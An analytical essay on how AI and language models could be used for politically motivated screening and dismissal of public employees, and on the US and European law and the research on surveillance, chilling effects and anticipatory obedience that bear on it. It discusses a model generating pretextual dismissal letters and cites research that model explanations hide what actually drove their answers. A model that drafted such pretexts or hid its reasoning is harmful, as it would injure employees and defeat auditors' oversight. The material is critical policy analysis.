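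Turkish courts have begun to reopen cases. By October 2026, 1,598 of the 2,659 people in the 2025 judgments had asked for a retrial and 1,499 had been granted one, but only 24 had a final acquittal, according to Turkish government figures in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026). The other reopened cases were still pending, so the low number of acquittals shows that the remedy is slow but doesn't indicate how the retrials will end. People who never applied to Strasbourg may get no remedy. Mustafa Yeneroğlu, an independent member of parliament, has called for a law that would open retrials to people convicted on the same basis, according to Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026).

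### American law and the Houston teachers

The US Constitution requires some of these safeguards before a dismissal takes effect. James Loudermill, a security guard for Cleveland's schools, wrote on his job application that he had never been convicted of a felony. The school board later found a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and fired him for dishonesty without asking him about it. He said he thought the offence was a misdemeanour.

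In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Loudermill had a property interest in his job because Ohio law let the board dismiss him only for cause. The board therefore owed him notice of the charge, an explanation of its evidence and a chance to reply before firing him. This hearing could be brief if a fuller one followed. The case illustrates why a correct database match isn't enough. Loudermill did have a conviction, but the record could not show what he believed when he filled in his job application.

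This protection covers only people with such an interest in their jobs, and reclassifying federal posts as at-will may remove that interest. The protection also leaves open how much an employer must explain when its evidence is an algorithm's output.

A federal court in Texas considered a challenge to algorithmic teacher ratings in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers using software, made by the company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results compared with other teachers in the state. In 2012 the district adopted a goal of removing 85% of teachers with ineffective ratings. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores.

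The judge, Stephen Smith, found that teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district admitted that mistakes could occur, but it would not promptly correct them. Changing a single teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might alter everyone else's score. Smith concluded that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but reasoned that a public agency should stop using a secret algorithm for such decisions if it made due process impossible.

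The district settled later in 2017, before trial, and agreed not to use these scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified. The ruling does not bind other courts. Smith also rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all, so a district that published its formula might have won even if the formula was bad.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

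In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based solely on automated processing. It has exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

An employer might try to avoid the rule by having a manager sign each dismissal letter. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a loyalty score could count as the decision if managers nearly always followed it.

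The Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

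Both judgments concern private companies and credit, and it is unclear how courts would apply them to a purge. The GDPR does not cover national security activities, and governments can restrict these rights by law for reasons such as public security. An incumbent would probably describe the people he wanted to dismiss as security risks.

### Reasons written after the choice

All these cases are about reasons that were missing or hidden. A language model can supply as many reasons as an agency wants.

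Suppose an agency picks 200 employees because of their politics. It gives a model the staff rules and each person's expense claims, timesheets, door records and emails, and asks it to find breaches. The model drafts a letter to each employee citing the rule, the date and the document. A manager signs each letter and offers a hearing. The original list never enters the personnel file. Each employee gets notice, reasons and evidence, and the reviewer sees that the employee did break the rule.

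Such searches would rarely come up empty. If an agency has 40 rules, and an employee has a 5% chance of having broken each one over ten years, the chance that she has broken at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

This assumes that the breaches are independent. If the same careless people break most of the rules, the figure would be lower.

There is no documented case of a government using a model this way. When American agencies dismissed probationary workers by form letter in 2025, the identical wording helped to show that nobody had assessed the workers' performance. A model could have removed that evidence by writing each worker a different letter that quoted her own records. It might invent some breaches, but an employee can disprove an invented breach more easily than she can excuse a real but trivial one.

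### What could expose a pretext

The best evidence that a dismissal was political would probably come from employees who did the same thing and kept their jobs. Suppose 3,000 employees filed late expense claims and the agency dismissed 200 of them for it. Of the 3,000, 400 had signed a letter criticising the minister. If the agency dismissed 120 of the signatories (30%) and 80 of the other 2,600 (about 3%), the selection would look political even if the reason given in every dismissal letter were accurate.

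The agency might reply that the signatories' breaches were worse. A statistician could check this by comparing people of similar rank with similar numbers of late claims. One dismissed employee could not do this alone, because she would need the records of colleagues who kept their jobs. Unions, inspectors and courts have a better chance of getting them. The method also works only for large purges, since a handful of dismissals can look lopsided by chance.

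The software's logs could show whose files the agency searched, when, on whose instructions and what it asked the model to find. The order of events matters most. If an official searched one employee's expenses before anyone had complained about them, and never searched her colleagues', he probably did not choose her because of her expenses. An expert could also give the model the same instructions and the files of people who kept their jobs. If it wrote equally damning letters about them, the breaches it alleged against her would not explain why the agency dismissed her and kept them.

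But officials can decide in conversation whom to dismiss and use the software only afterwards. They can also delete records, as FEMA officials did with their Signal messages. A duty to keep the logs would help only if judges penalised an agency that failed to produce them, for instance by presuming that the missing records supported the employee.

### Whether software is easier to audit than people

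Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms, if properly regulated, can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager may hide his motives or not understand them himself, and nobody can rerun his decision with one fact changed, whereas an auditor can rerun software this way thousands of times.

An explicit scoring method can be easier to challenge than a personal judgment. Outsiders could test the Turkish navy's published scorecard for bias against successful officers, which they could not have done with an admiral's private suspicions. The Houston teachers had a specific calculation to challenge in court, where a head teacher's vague bad impression might well have survived.

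However, auditors need access to the system, and the people running a purge have an incentive to refuse it. Auditors also can't rely on a language model's own account of its reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models often followed the pattern on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned it. An auditor should therefore change the inputs and compare the results, for example by submitting two files that are identical except that only one records the person's signature on a critical letter.

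Even that test covers only the part of the decision the agency gave to the software. An incumbent who expects an audit can choose the targets himself and have the model search their files for breaches, which it may do without political bias. A reviewer would then have to ask both whether the breach was real and why the agency searched this employee's file.

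## Legal limits on political profiling of public employees

An employee who can prove why an agency searched her file still has to show that the reason was unlawful. American law mostly limits an agency's power to dismiss, reject or punish someone over politics, though one statute also limits the records an agency may keep. European law makes it hard for a government employer even to collect political information.

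### The patronage cases

A new Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, dismissed Republican employees who lacked a Democratic sponsor. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and association, forbids such dismissals. The main opinion made an exception for policymaking posts, so that elected leaders can carry out the policies voters chose.

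The U.S. Supreme Court refined the exception in *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), a case about two Republican public defenders. It held that the employer must show that the job requires a particular party affiliation, and that calling the employee a policymaker is not enough. The coach of a state university's football team, for example, makes policy but does not need to belong to a particular party to coach well. A governor's speechwriter, however, may need to share the governor's political views.

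*Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the rule to hiring, promotion, transfers and recalls after layoffs. Illinois's governor had frozen about 60,000 state posts, and a special office decided who could fill them. The plaintiffs, one of whom wanted to be a prison guard, alleged that this office checked whether applicants had voted in Republican primaries, given the party money or won the support of local party officials. The court ruled for the plaintiffs by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that patronage strengthens political parties. Software could now run the same checks on every applicant in minutes, but a decision based on them would be just as unlawful.

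The government could argue that the exception for policymaking jobs lets it dismiss anyone in Schedule Policy/Career over politics, because the civil service statute also refers to "policy-making" posts. That argument looks weak after *Branti*, and OPM has undermined it by promising to fill these jobs "on a nonpartisan basis". An epidemiologist seems closer to *Branti*'s example of a football coach, whose party is irrelevant to the job, than to its example of a speechwriter, who needs to share the governor's politics. But lower courts have allowed political dismissals of many government lawyers and senior deputies, so the exception probably covers some of the 8,000 reclassified employees.

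The larger problem for these employees is proving that they were dismissed for their politics, since an agency that doesn't have to give a reason will not volunteer a political one. Even if an employee shows that politics played a part, the agency can win under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977) by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway for a lawful reason. The agency can look for such a reason in advance by using a language model to search her records for minor breaches.

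### What employees may say

In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the leading case on employee speech, the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whom a school board had dismissed for criticising its finances in a letter to a newspaper. Courts now weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on public matters against the employer's interest in running an efficient service.

This test can protect very hostile remarks. In 1981 a clerk in a Texas constable's office heard that someone had shot President Reagan, and told a colleague she hoped the next attempt would succeed. The constable fired her. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987) the Supreme Court ruled for her, partly because she had no policymaking role and her remark had not disrupted the office. But under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the First Amendment does not protect anything employees say as part of their official duties.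 An official who attacks a policy on her own social media account is therefore better protected than one who attacks it in a memo to her boss.

People whom a screening tool wrongly flags as disloyal can also sue. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police department demoted a detective after colleagues saw him holding a campaign sign for the mayor's opponent. He was collecting the sign for his bedridden mother, but his superiors wrongly thought he supported the candidate. The Supreme Court held that he could sue because his claim depended on the department's motive.

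### Prohibited personnel practices

Congress has added more specific rules in section 2302(b) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which lists "prohibited personnel practices". Officials may not discriminate based on political affiliation where another law or rule forbids it, coerce political activity, or punish someone for refusing to break the law. In an example from the Justice Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, a supervisor tells an applicant that he will not get a promotion unless he votes for her favourite candidate. Officials also may not discriminate based on conduct that does not affect anyone's work, which should cover most private political posts.

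The list allows officials to consider a statement about an employee's "character, loyalty, or suitability" if it is based on the writer's personal knowledge or records. Congress presumably had references from supervisors in mind. A language model has no personal knowledge of anyone, but an agency might argue that the model's output is based on records.

The statute has large gaps. It does not cover the FBI or posts that the government had classed as policymaking before the disputed action, and the president can exclude other posts. Schedule Policy/Career employees cannot take complaints to the Office of Special Counsel. Instead, OPM's *Policy Template* suggests giving them 15 business days to complain to their agency's own lawyers, who investigate and decide. Under this procedure, employees cannot appeal, but the agency head or general counsel may reopen the case.

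Kupor has said that disagreement with the administration's priorities matters only if employees act to thwart them, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). If agencies followed that standard, a score for hostile opinions would be useless. But an employee dismissed because of such a score would struggle to enforce the standard.

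### Records of political views

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records federal agencies may keep about people. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal, citing the White House's lists of enemies and invasions of federal employees' privacy in the McCarthy era. Section (e)(7) bars agencies from keeping any "record describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". The act's definition of keeping a record includes collecting and using it.

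An agency may keep such a record only if a statute expressly authorises it, the person concerned authorises it, or it is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. The law enforcement exception is the easiest to stretch, since an agency could call a search for critics a leak investigation. Appeals courts also disagree about what this exception requires. One held in 1996 that the FBI need only justify collecting a record, while another held in 2019 that it must also justify keeping it.

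Otherwise the rule is broad. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), an appeals court applied it to a videotape of employees complaining to managers at a meeting, even though the agency had not filed the tape under anyone's name. The rule also covers public speech, so an agency can't avoid it by collecting only public social media posts.

### The ruling on DOGE's access to personnel records

The act also restricts who may see records that an agency holds lawfully. An agency can share records with its own employees only if they need the records for their duties. This restriction was the main issue in the lawsuit that unions and federal workers brought in February 2025 over DOGE's access to OPM's systems.

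According to Judge Denise Cote's preliminary opinion of June 2025 in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, reproduced by FindLaw, OPM opened at least 14 systems to people working on DOGE's agenda, starting on the day of Trump's inauguration. The systems held personnel files, performance reviews, job applications and health insurance data. An OPM audit named 20 people with access, including three of the agency's new leaders. Each had administrative access to at least one system, which can allow a user to change or delete data. Ten of the 20 had not logged in by early March.

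The opinion also cites a letter from staff of the former US Digital Service, which Trump had turned into the US DOGE Service. They wrote that the White House had interviewed them on 21 January 2025 and asked about their political loyalties, and that about a third of them lost their jobs on 14 February. The letter is first-hand evidence that officials asked such questions, but it does not show that the answers decided who lost their jobs.

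On 20 October 2026 Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing the records and failing to safeguard them. The government had argued that the DOGE staff were OPM employees who needed the records to modernise its technology. Cote found no evidence that modernisation had prompted the access. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that earlier modernisation projects had not needed such data. She also rejected the argument that the case was moot because DOGE's temporary organisation had ended in July, since the same conduct could happen again.

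The government won on a separate claim that DOGE had exceeded its legal authority, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). The government's lawyers told Judge Cote in July that DOGE staff could no longer see the plaintiffs' data, and that OPM had found no sign that anyone had extracted it or shared it improperly. Trujillo (2026), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, agrees in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that OPM has withdrawn the access.

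Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want the government to delete any copied data. In EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also ask her to stop OPM from giving employees records merely because they might "need to be prepared" for future events. Without such an order, an incumbent could assemble the data for loyalty screening before admitting to any purpose. Cote's ruling concerns access to the records, however, and she did not find that anyone had searched them for political opinions.

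Judge John Bates was more cautious in a similar case about three other agencies. He refused to rule for either side without a trial because it was unclear whether the DOGE staff were employees of those agencies (Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*).

### European limits

Germany began checking officials and applicants for public jobs for extremist links in 1972. Dorothea Vogt, who taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony, lost her post because she was active in the German Communist Party, which was legal. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for her by ten votes to nine. It accepted that Germany, given its history, could require civil servants to be loyal to the constitution. But it found that Germany had made this duty absolute for all civil servants, whatever their jobs, and noted that nobody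 had accused Vogt of indoctrinating her pupils.

The narrow vote shows how much discretion European governments have. In 1986 the same court rejected complaints by two German teachers because it considered their cases to be about recruitment, and the European Convention on Human Rights gives no right to a civil service job. *Rutan* gives American applicants stronger protection.

European data protection law is stricter than the Privacy Act. Article 9 of the GDPR bars employers, including most public bodies, from processing data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone can infer from other data. Article 9 would therefore almost certainly cover a model's guess about an employee's politics.

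A government employer could try to invoke several exceptions. Consent is a weak basis, because an employee can seldom refuse her boss freely. Another exception covers information that people have "manifestly" made public, but it doesn't clearly allow an employer to infer opinions they never stated. The employer would also still need a lawful and proportionate purpose. The most worrying exception lets national law authorise processing for "substantial public interest". An incumbent with a parliamentary majority could pass such a law, although courts could strike it down as disproportionate.

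Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned two uses of AI on biometric data, such as faces and voices. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from such data, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use AI to infer an individual's political opinions from it. An agency could not legally use Kosinski's method to predict its employees' politics from photographs, but neither ban covers using a language model to analyze their emails.

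The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate workers or inform dismissals as high-risk. Employers using these systems will have to arrange human oversight, keep logs and tell workers that the systems are being used on them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Until then, people profiled from their writing will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

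### Ranking staff by hostility

Suppose an agency uses a language model to score each employee's hostility to the government, based on their work emails and public posts. The agency stores the ranking and dismisses the 200 employees with the highest scores.

| Step | United States | EU country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning work email for malware or leaked files | Allowed | Allowed if proportionate and staff know about it |
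| Reading employees' public posts | Reading is allowed, but recording political views is usually unlawful | Arguable for a specific work-related reason, otherwise unlawful |
| Scoring hostility and storing the ranking | Unlawful for private political speech, arguable for official memos | Unlawful without a valid national law |
| Dismissing ordinary staff because of the ranking | Unlawful | Unlawful |
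| Dismissing staff in policy posts because of it | Arguable | Arguable, depending on the post and national law |
| Investigating signs that someone with a clearance leaked secrets | Allowed | Allowed under national law |

American agencies have wide powers to search their own systems. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's search of an officer's messages on a work pager because the search had a legitimate work-related purpose and was not excessive. A search for critics of the president has no legitimate work-related purpose. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) because the country's courts had not checked whether a private company had warned an employee that it might read his messages.

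The third step is harder to judge in the United States because the model would mix different kinds of speech. After *Garcetti*, a memo warning that a policy will fail is probably not an exercise of First Amendment rights, so section (e)(7) may not cover a record of it. The First Amendment probably does protect a joke about the president in an email to a friend. If the agency combined both in one score, it would have trouble defending any part of that score.

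A government could most plausibly disguise such a system as security monitoring. Since 2011, American agencies with classified networks have had to run insider-threat programmes, which monitor for signs such as unusual downloads. Under a 2016 directive, investigators may also read the public social media posts of people who hold or seek security clearances, but may not demand their passwords. They can look for foreign influence or support for violence against the government, but criticising a president does not count as either.

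An official could redirect screening software at critics by changing a few lines of its instructions. If the agency then revoked an employee's clearance, she could lose any job that required one. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) bars the Merit Systems Protection Board from reviewing whether such a decision was justified. In Europe, the AI Act and the GDPR both exempt national security activities, but the European Convention on Human Rights still applies.

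### Who can enforce the rules

The first difficulty in challenging secret profiling is finding out about it. Even people who suspect it may be unable to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that feeling deterred from speaking by a surveillance programme is not enough to establish standing.

A person who proves a Privacy Act violation may still win little. Damages require an intentional or wilful violation, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that a pilot could not recover for emotional distress after federal agencies shared his HIV status. In the OPM case, Cote held that the plaintiffs could seek an injunction only through the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agencies, as EFF explains. A proposed class action against DOGE in Washington is testing whether federal employees can sue directly under the Privacy Act. Judge Christopher Cooper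 let it proceed in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026).

Ordinary federal employees must usually appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board before going to court, even if their objection is constitutional. The president can now replace the board's members, and can also replace the head of the Office of Special Counsel, as Trump did in February 2025. Reclassified employees can no longer appeal to the board, but they can probably still ask a court to reinstate them on First Amendment grounds. If the administration wins the Article II cases, the civil service statutes will be weaker, but First Amendment claims will not automatically fail.

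Agencies' own AI policies offer less protection. A Department of Homeland Security directive, in force since September 2026, bans improper use of AI to monitor individuals on a large scale or to predict their emotions or behaviour. But the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including that ban, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that waivers never expire and require no independent review or notice to Congress.

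A waiver must be consistent with the law, so it could not authorise a record that the Privacy Act forbids. But it could remove the internal check that might have stopped a project before anyone outside the department knew about it. Even without a waiver, the word "improper" is vague enough for officials to decide that a project is permitted.

European employees can complain to a data protection authority, which EU law requires to be independent, and can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. However, each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined under the GDPR. Governments can also interfere with the authority itself. Hungary's government ended its data protection commissioner's term early, at the end of 2011, by abolishing his office. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this unlawful in April 2014, more than two years after a new authority took over.

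## How officials behave when they know they are watched

Few officials who suspect their employer of political profiling will go to court. Most will be more careful about what they say and write. Their caution changes both the messages a screener can search and the advice that reaches the leader.

### Why an office can look loyal

The economist Timur Kuran analysed this kind of caution in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In his terms, someone falsifies her preference when social pressure makes her public preference (what she tells others she wants) differ from her private preference (what she really wants). Whether she speaks honestly depends partly on how many people already do, because joining a crowd of critics is safer than being the only one. Her threshold is the number of other critics she needs to see before she will speak.

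Suppose that ten officials all privately object to an order, and that their thresholds are:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The official with a threshold of 0 objects whatever the others do. One critic isn't enough to make anyone else object, so the minister takes the other nine for supporters and the critic for a crank. Then an official with a threshold of 2 gets a job offer elsewhere, and her threshold falls to 1. She objects, and two critics are enough for the other official with a threshold of 2. His objection brings in the official with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten have objected. Nobody has changed their mind about the order, and the average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

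In this example, an incumbent can gain a lot by dismissing one person. If the minister had fired the official with a threshold of 0 at the start, the job offer would have changed nothing, and the other nine would have stayed quiet.

Kuran's 1991 article *Now out of Never* uses this reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part. The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Such cascades are rare, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a later study of Kuran's theory, finds that their likelihood depends heavily on how much people know about what others are doing. An official with a threshold of 7 will never speak if she trusts only three colleagues enough to discuss the order. Monitoring that drives officials out of group chats could therefore protect an incumbent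 even if it identifies no critics.

People falsify their preferences in democracies too, and not only under the current US administration. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes recent conversations in which people told him they had never liked diversity programmes but couldn't say so until now.

### The dictator's dilemma

Fear also hides discontent from the ruler. In his chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe writes that power cannot give dictators "the minds of their subjects". The dilemma he describes is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about who supports him, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

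Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turn the idea into a model. Let p be the chance that the ruler is popular, judged before anyone speaks. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one still appears to receive it with probability q, which rises with repression. After seeing a cheering crowd, the ruler should put the chance that he is popular at:

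p / (p + (1 − p)·q)

If p is 0.4 and repression is mild enough for q to be 0.1, the cheering raises his estimate from 40% to 87%. If repression is harsh enough for q to be 0.9, the estimate rises only to 43%.

Gehlbach and colleagues doubt that this necessarily makes a repressive ruler less safe. A large security force also makes it easier to suppress a challenge, so a very repressive ruler can crack down every time without knowing whether the threat is real. A moderately repressive ruler may instead gamble that the applause is sincere. Their example of a ruler who lost this gamble is Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania. He addressed a crowd in December 1989, heard jeers instead of the cheers he expected, and was executed four days later.

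Weak job protection similarly lets an incumbent avoid the dilemma inside a government. If he can easily dismiss officials, he can remove everyone whose loyalty he doubts without ever finding out which of them were loyal.

The model also assumes that the ruler and his opponents see the same evidence, so discontented people are as uncertain as he is. Software that reads private messages could change this by showing the ruler how many critics he has while each critic still feels alone.

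### Obeying before anyone gives an order

Anticipatory obedience means doing what someone thinks a superior wants before being ordered to. The historian Timothy Snyder popularised the term in *On Tyranny* (2017), whose first lesson is not to obey in advance. He gives the example of Austria in 1938, where many people turned on their Jewish neighbours without waiting for instructions. In his view, this showed the Nazi leadership how far it could go.

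Suppose an official cancels a climate study. If she already thought the study was a waste of money, she sincerely agrees with the new minister. If the minister lawfully told her to cancel it, she is obeying an order, whatever she thinks of it. If she values the study but cancels it without being told to, because she guesses the minister would be pleased, she is obeying in advance. An outsider sees a cancelled study in all three cases. Knowing whether an order exists and how she treated such studies under the previous minister would help tell them apart.

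Anticipatory obedience benefits an incumbent partly because it leaves no order for a court to review. But some behaviour that looks like obedience is concealment. An employee of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration told CNN (2025) that scientists had stopped taking meeting notes in Google Docs, and that managers had urged them to write the notes offline and then post a clean version without terms such as "climate change". If the scientists continued the same research, they had changed only what a search would find.

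### How people react to surveillance

CNN interviewed more than a dozen federal employees in February 2025, two months before Reuters reported the alleged AI monitoring at the EPA. Some had begun turning off their phones at home or talking in person instead of on Microsoft Teams. A few had bought bags that block electromagnetic signals. One avoided using words on Teams that "might stand out if you were running a language model". CNN could not establish whether monitoring had changed, and the General Services Administration, the government's procurement agency, said it had no plans to surveil employees. The interviews show that some employees changed their behaviour because of a rumour, but not how many did.

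The best-known measurement of such an effect covers the period around June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents about US online surveillance from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles received 81 million views in total. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. Views dropped by roughly 30% at the break between the two lines. Citizen Lab's summary, *Chilling Effects* (2016), reports a larger fall for the topics that survey respondents considered especially private.

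The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the data covered only desktop computers while readers were moving to phones. That shift, though, would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have made interest in terrorism unusually high just before the disclosures. An earlier study that used a similar method on Google searches found a fall of only 5%. Neither study involved an employer who could fire the reader, so officials may well react more strongly.

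Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that monitoring changes what managers see more than how well people work. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers, found that on average, electronic monitoring slightly increased stress and did not improve performance. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein describes an experiment at a Chinese phone factory where curtains hid some production lines from managers. Output on those lines rose by 10–15%. The workers knew faster methods than the official ones but had avoided using them when a manager could see.

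### Surveys of American officials

In November and December 2025, the Partnership for Public Service polled 11,083 career federal employees in the largest recent survey to include questions about reprisals. Only 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution.

Kupor dismissed the survey because only about 0.5% of the workforce had answered, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. Max Stier, the Partnership's chief executive, replied in Government Executive's *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores ‘layer cake of trauma’* (2026) that the respondents couldn't be the most disgruntled employees, because most of those had already left in 2025.

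Kupor's objection is the stronger one. The Partnership weighted its government-wide results, but weighting can't fully correct for unhappy people being more likely to answer. The survey could have produced 22.5% even if half of all employees were confident, provided the other half were about three and a half times as likely to respond. That is quite possible with a response rate this low. Even so, thousands of officials said they lacked this confidence, which matters whatever the exact share.

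The American Foreign Service Association's *At the Breaking Point* (2025) had a much better response. The association, the diplomats' union, surveyed its active members in August and September 2025, and more than 2,100, or about a third, replied, according to Shinn (2025) in *U.S. Foreign Service at the Breaking Point*. Among those reconsidering their careers, 41% mentioned fear of being personally targeted and 65% politicisation. The union was campaigning against the administration's changes and surveyed only its own members, so the results may not represent all diplomats.

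Gallup's data give a milder picture. In *What 2025 Federal Reforms Did to Worker Engagement*, Makridis and Lloyd compared federal workers with state and local ones. In the second quarter of 2025, the share of workers who were engaged fell six percentage points more among federal workers than among their peers. By early 2026 the gap was four points, too small to distinguish from chance. Federal workers were also no more likely than their peers to be looking for another job, though they remained less satisfied. The comparison group makes this study more reliable on morale than the other two, but a measure of engagement does not show whether workers are willing to contradict a superior.

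The government will now have less information on this. It cancelled its annual staff survey in 2025 and formally ended it in November 2026, replacing it with shorter surveys by individual agencies. Employees and good-government groups warned that agencies will miss important information (Wagner, 2026, *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*).

### How staff adapt to a loyalty score

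Officials who know what a screener is looking for can supply it. The American Foreign Service Association says that diplomats' evaluations now include a rating for "fidelity" to the administration, and 77% of its respondents called this a major or moderate concern. A diplomat can learn which phrases earn a good rating, and a friendly supervisor can write them into her evaluation. If everyone does this, the rating will no longer separate loyal diplomats from the rest.

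Message scanning could become less accurate in the same way. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 officials are disloyal, and that before anyone knows about the software, it flags 60% of the disloyal officials and 5% of the loyal ones. That makes 1,200 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones, so about 20% of the people flagged are disloyal. Once officials learn about the software, the disloyal ones become very careful because they have the most to hide, and it catches only 10% of them. The loyal ones worry less, and it still flags 3% of them. It now produces 200 correct flags and 2,940 wrong ones, so only about 6% of the people flagged are disloyal.

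The screener may respond by using information that officials can't easily control. An officer in Turkey's navy, for example, could close his own account at Bank Asya but couldn't change the points he got for a relative's dismissal. Such information is weaker evidence about the officer himself, so it will probably produce more false positives. People eventually adapt by avoiding colleagues and relatives who might raise their scores.

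An incumbent can get much of the silence that surveillance produces without any working software. In 2025, several State Department employees received a phone notice saying that their network traffic "may be monitored or modified". The department told CNN that it had made no significant recent changes to its policies on personal devices, but a routine notice can look sinister to people who already expect surveillance. One federal worker asked CNN, "Does the truth matter, if everyone believes it?" It may not matter much for deterrence. But an incumbent can't use a rumour to work out whom to dismiss, and the rumour will probably stop deterring people if nobody is ever punished.

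### Whether AI could detect insincerity

AI would weaken the dictator's dilemma if it could tell real support from pretence. People are bad at this. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of more than 200 studies found that people distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Software has done better in some tests. Riccardo Loconte and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on true and false statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. It classified about 79% of new statements correctly, but did little better than chance on a type of statement missing from its training data. Today's models are much more capable and may generalise better, but they would still lack examples from officials known to be sincere or insincere. An official could also ask another model to write her message, which would remove many of the clues in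 her style.

Even a perfect lie detector would flag many officials who would follow orders, because most of those who exaggerate their enthusiasm would probably still do as they were told. A perfect test of party preference would have the same weakness.

A more promising method is to compare what someone tells her superiors with what she tells her friends. This works only while she is unguarded with her friends, so it would work best on old messages. Officials can't rewrite ten years of archived email, and a language model can read all of it. For a while, an incumbent with such an archive could learn a good deal about what his staff used to think. The archive would become less useful as opinions changed and people left, and officials would be least candid in messages written after they learned of the search.

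### What leaders lose when staff are afraid

Frightened staff may keep bad news to themselves. The American Foreign Service Association warned its members by email in 2025 about the risks of offering candid advice, according to NBC News' *U.S. diplomats say they're reluctant to share inconvenient truths*. In China in 1959, Mao Zedong purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward. Local officials had already been exaggerating their harvests, and the purge made it much more dangerous to report the famine that was killing millions. Chinese officials today can stay safer by doing as little as possible.

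Other officials leave. Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026), in *Trauma, Not Dignity*, put the net loss of US federal staff between January 2025 and August 2026 at about 280,000, or 12.1%, and argue that many of the resignations were coerced. Newhouse (2026), in *‘Exit survey’ of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization*, reports that many leavers told academic researchers they had felt forced to resign. People who felt pushed out may have been more willing to answer an exit survey. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) also lists financial incentives, layoffs and hiring limits among the causes of the decline. Fear of surveillance probably explains only a small part of the decline.

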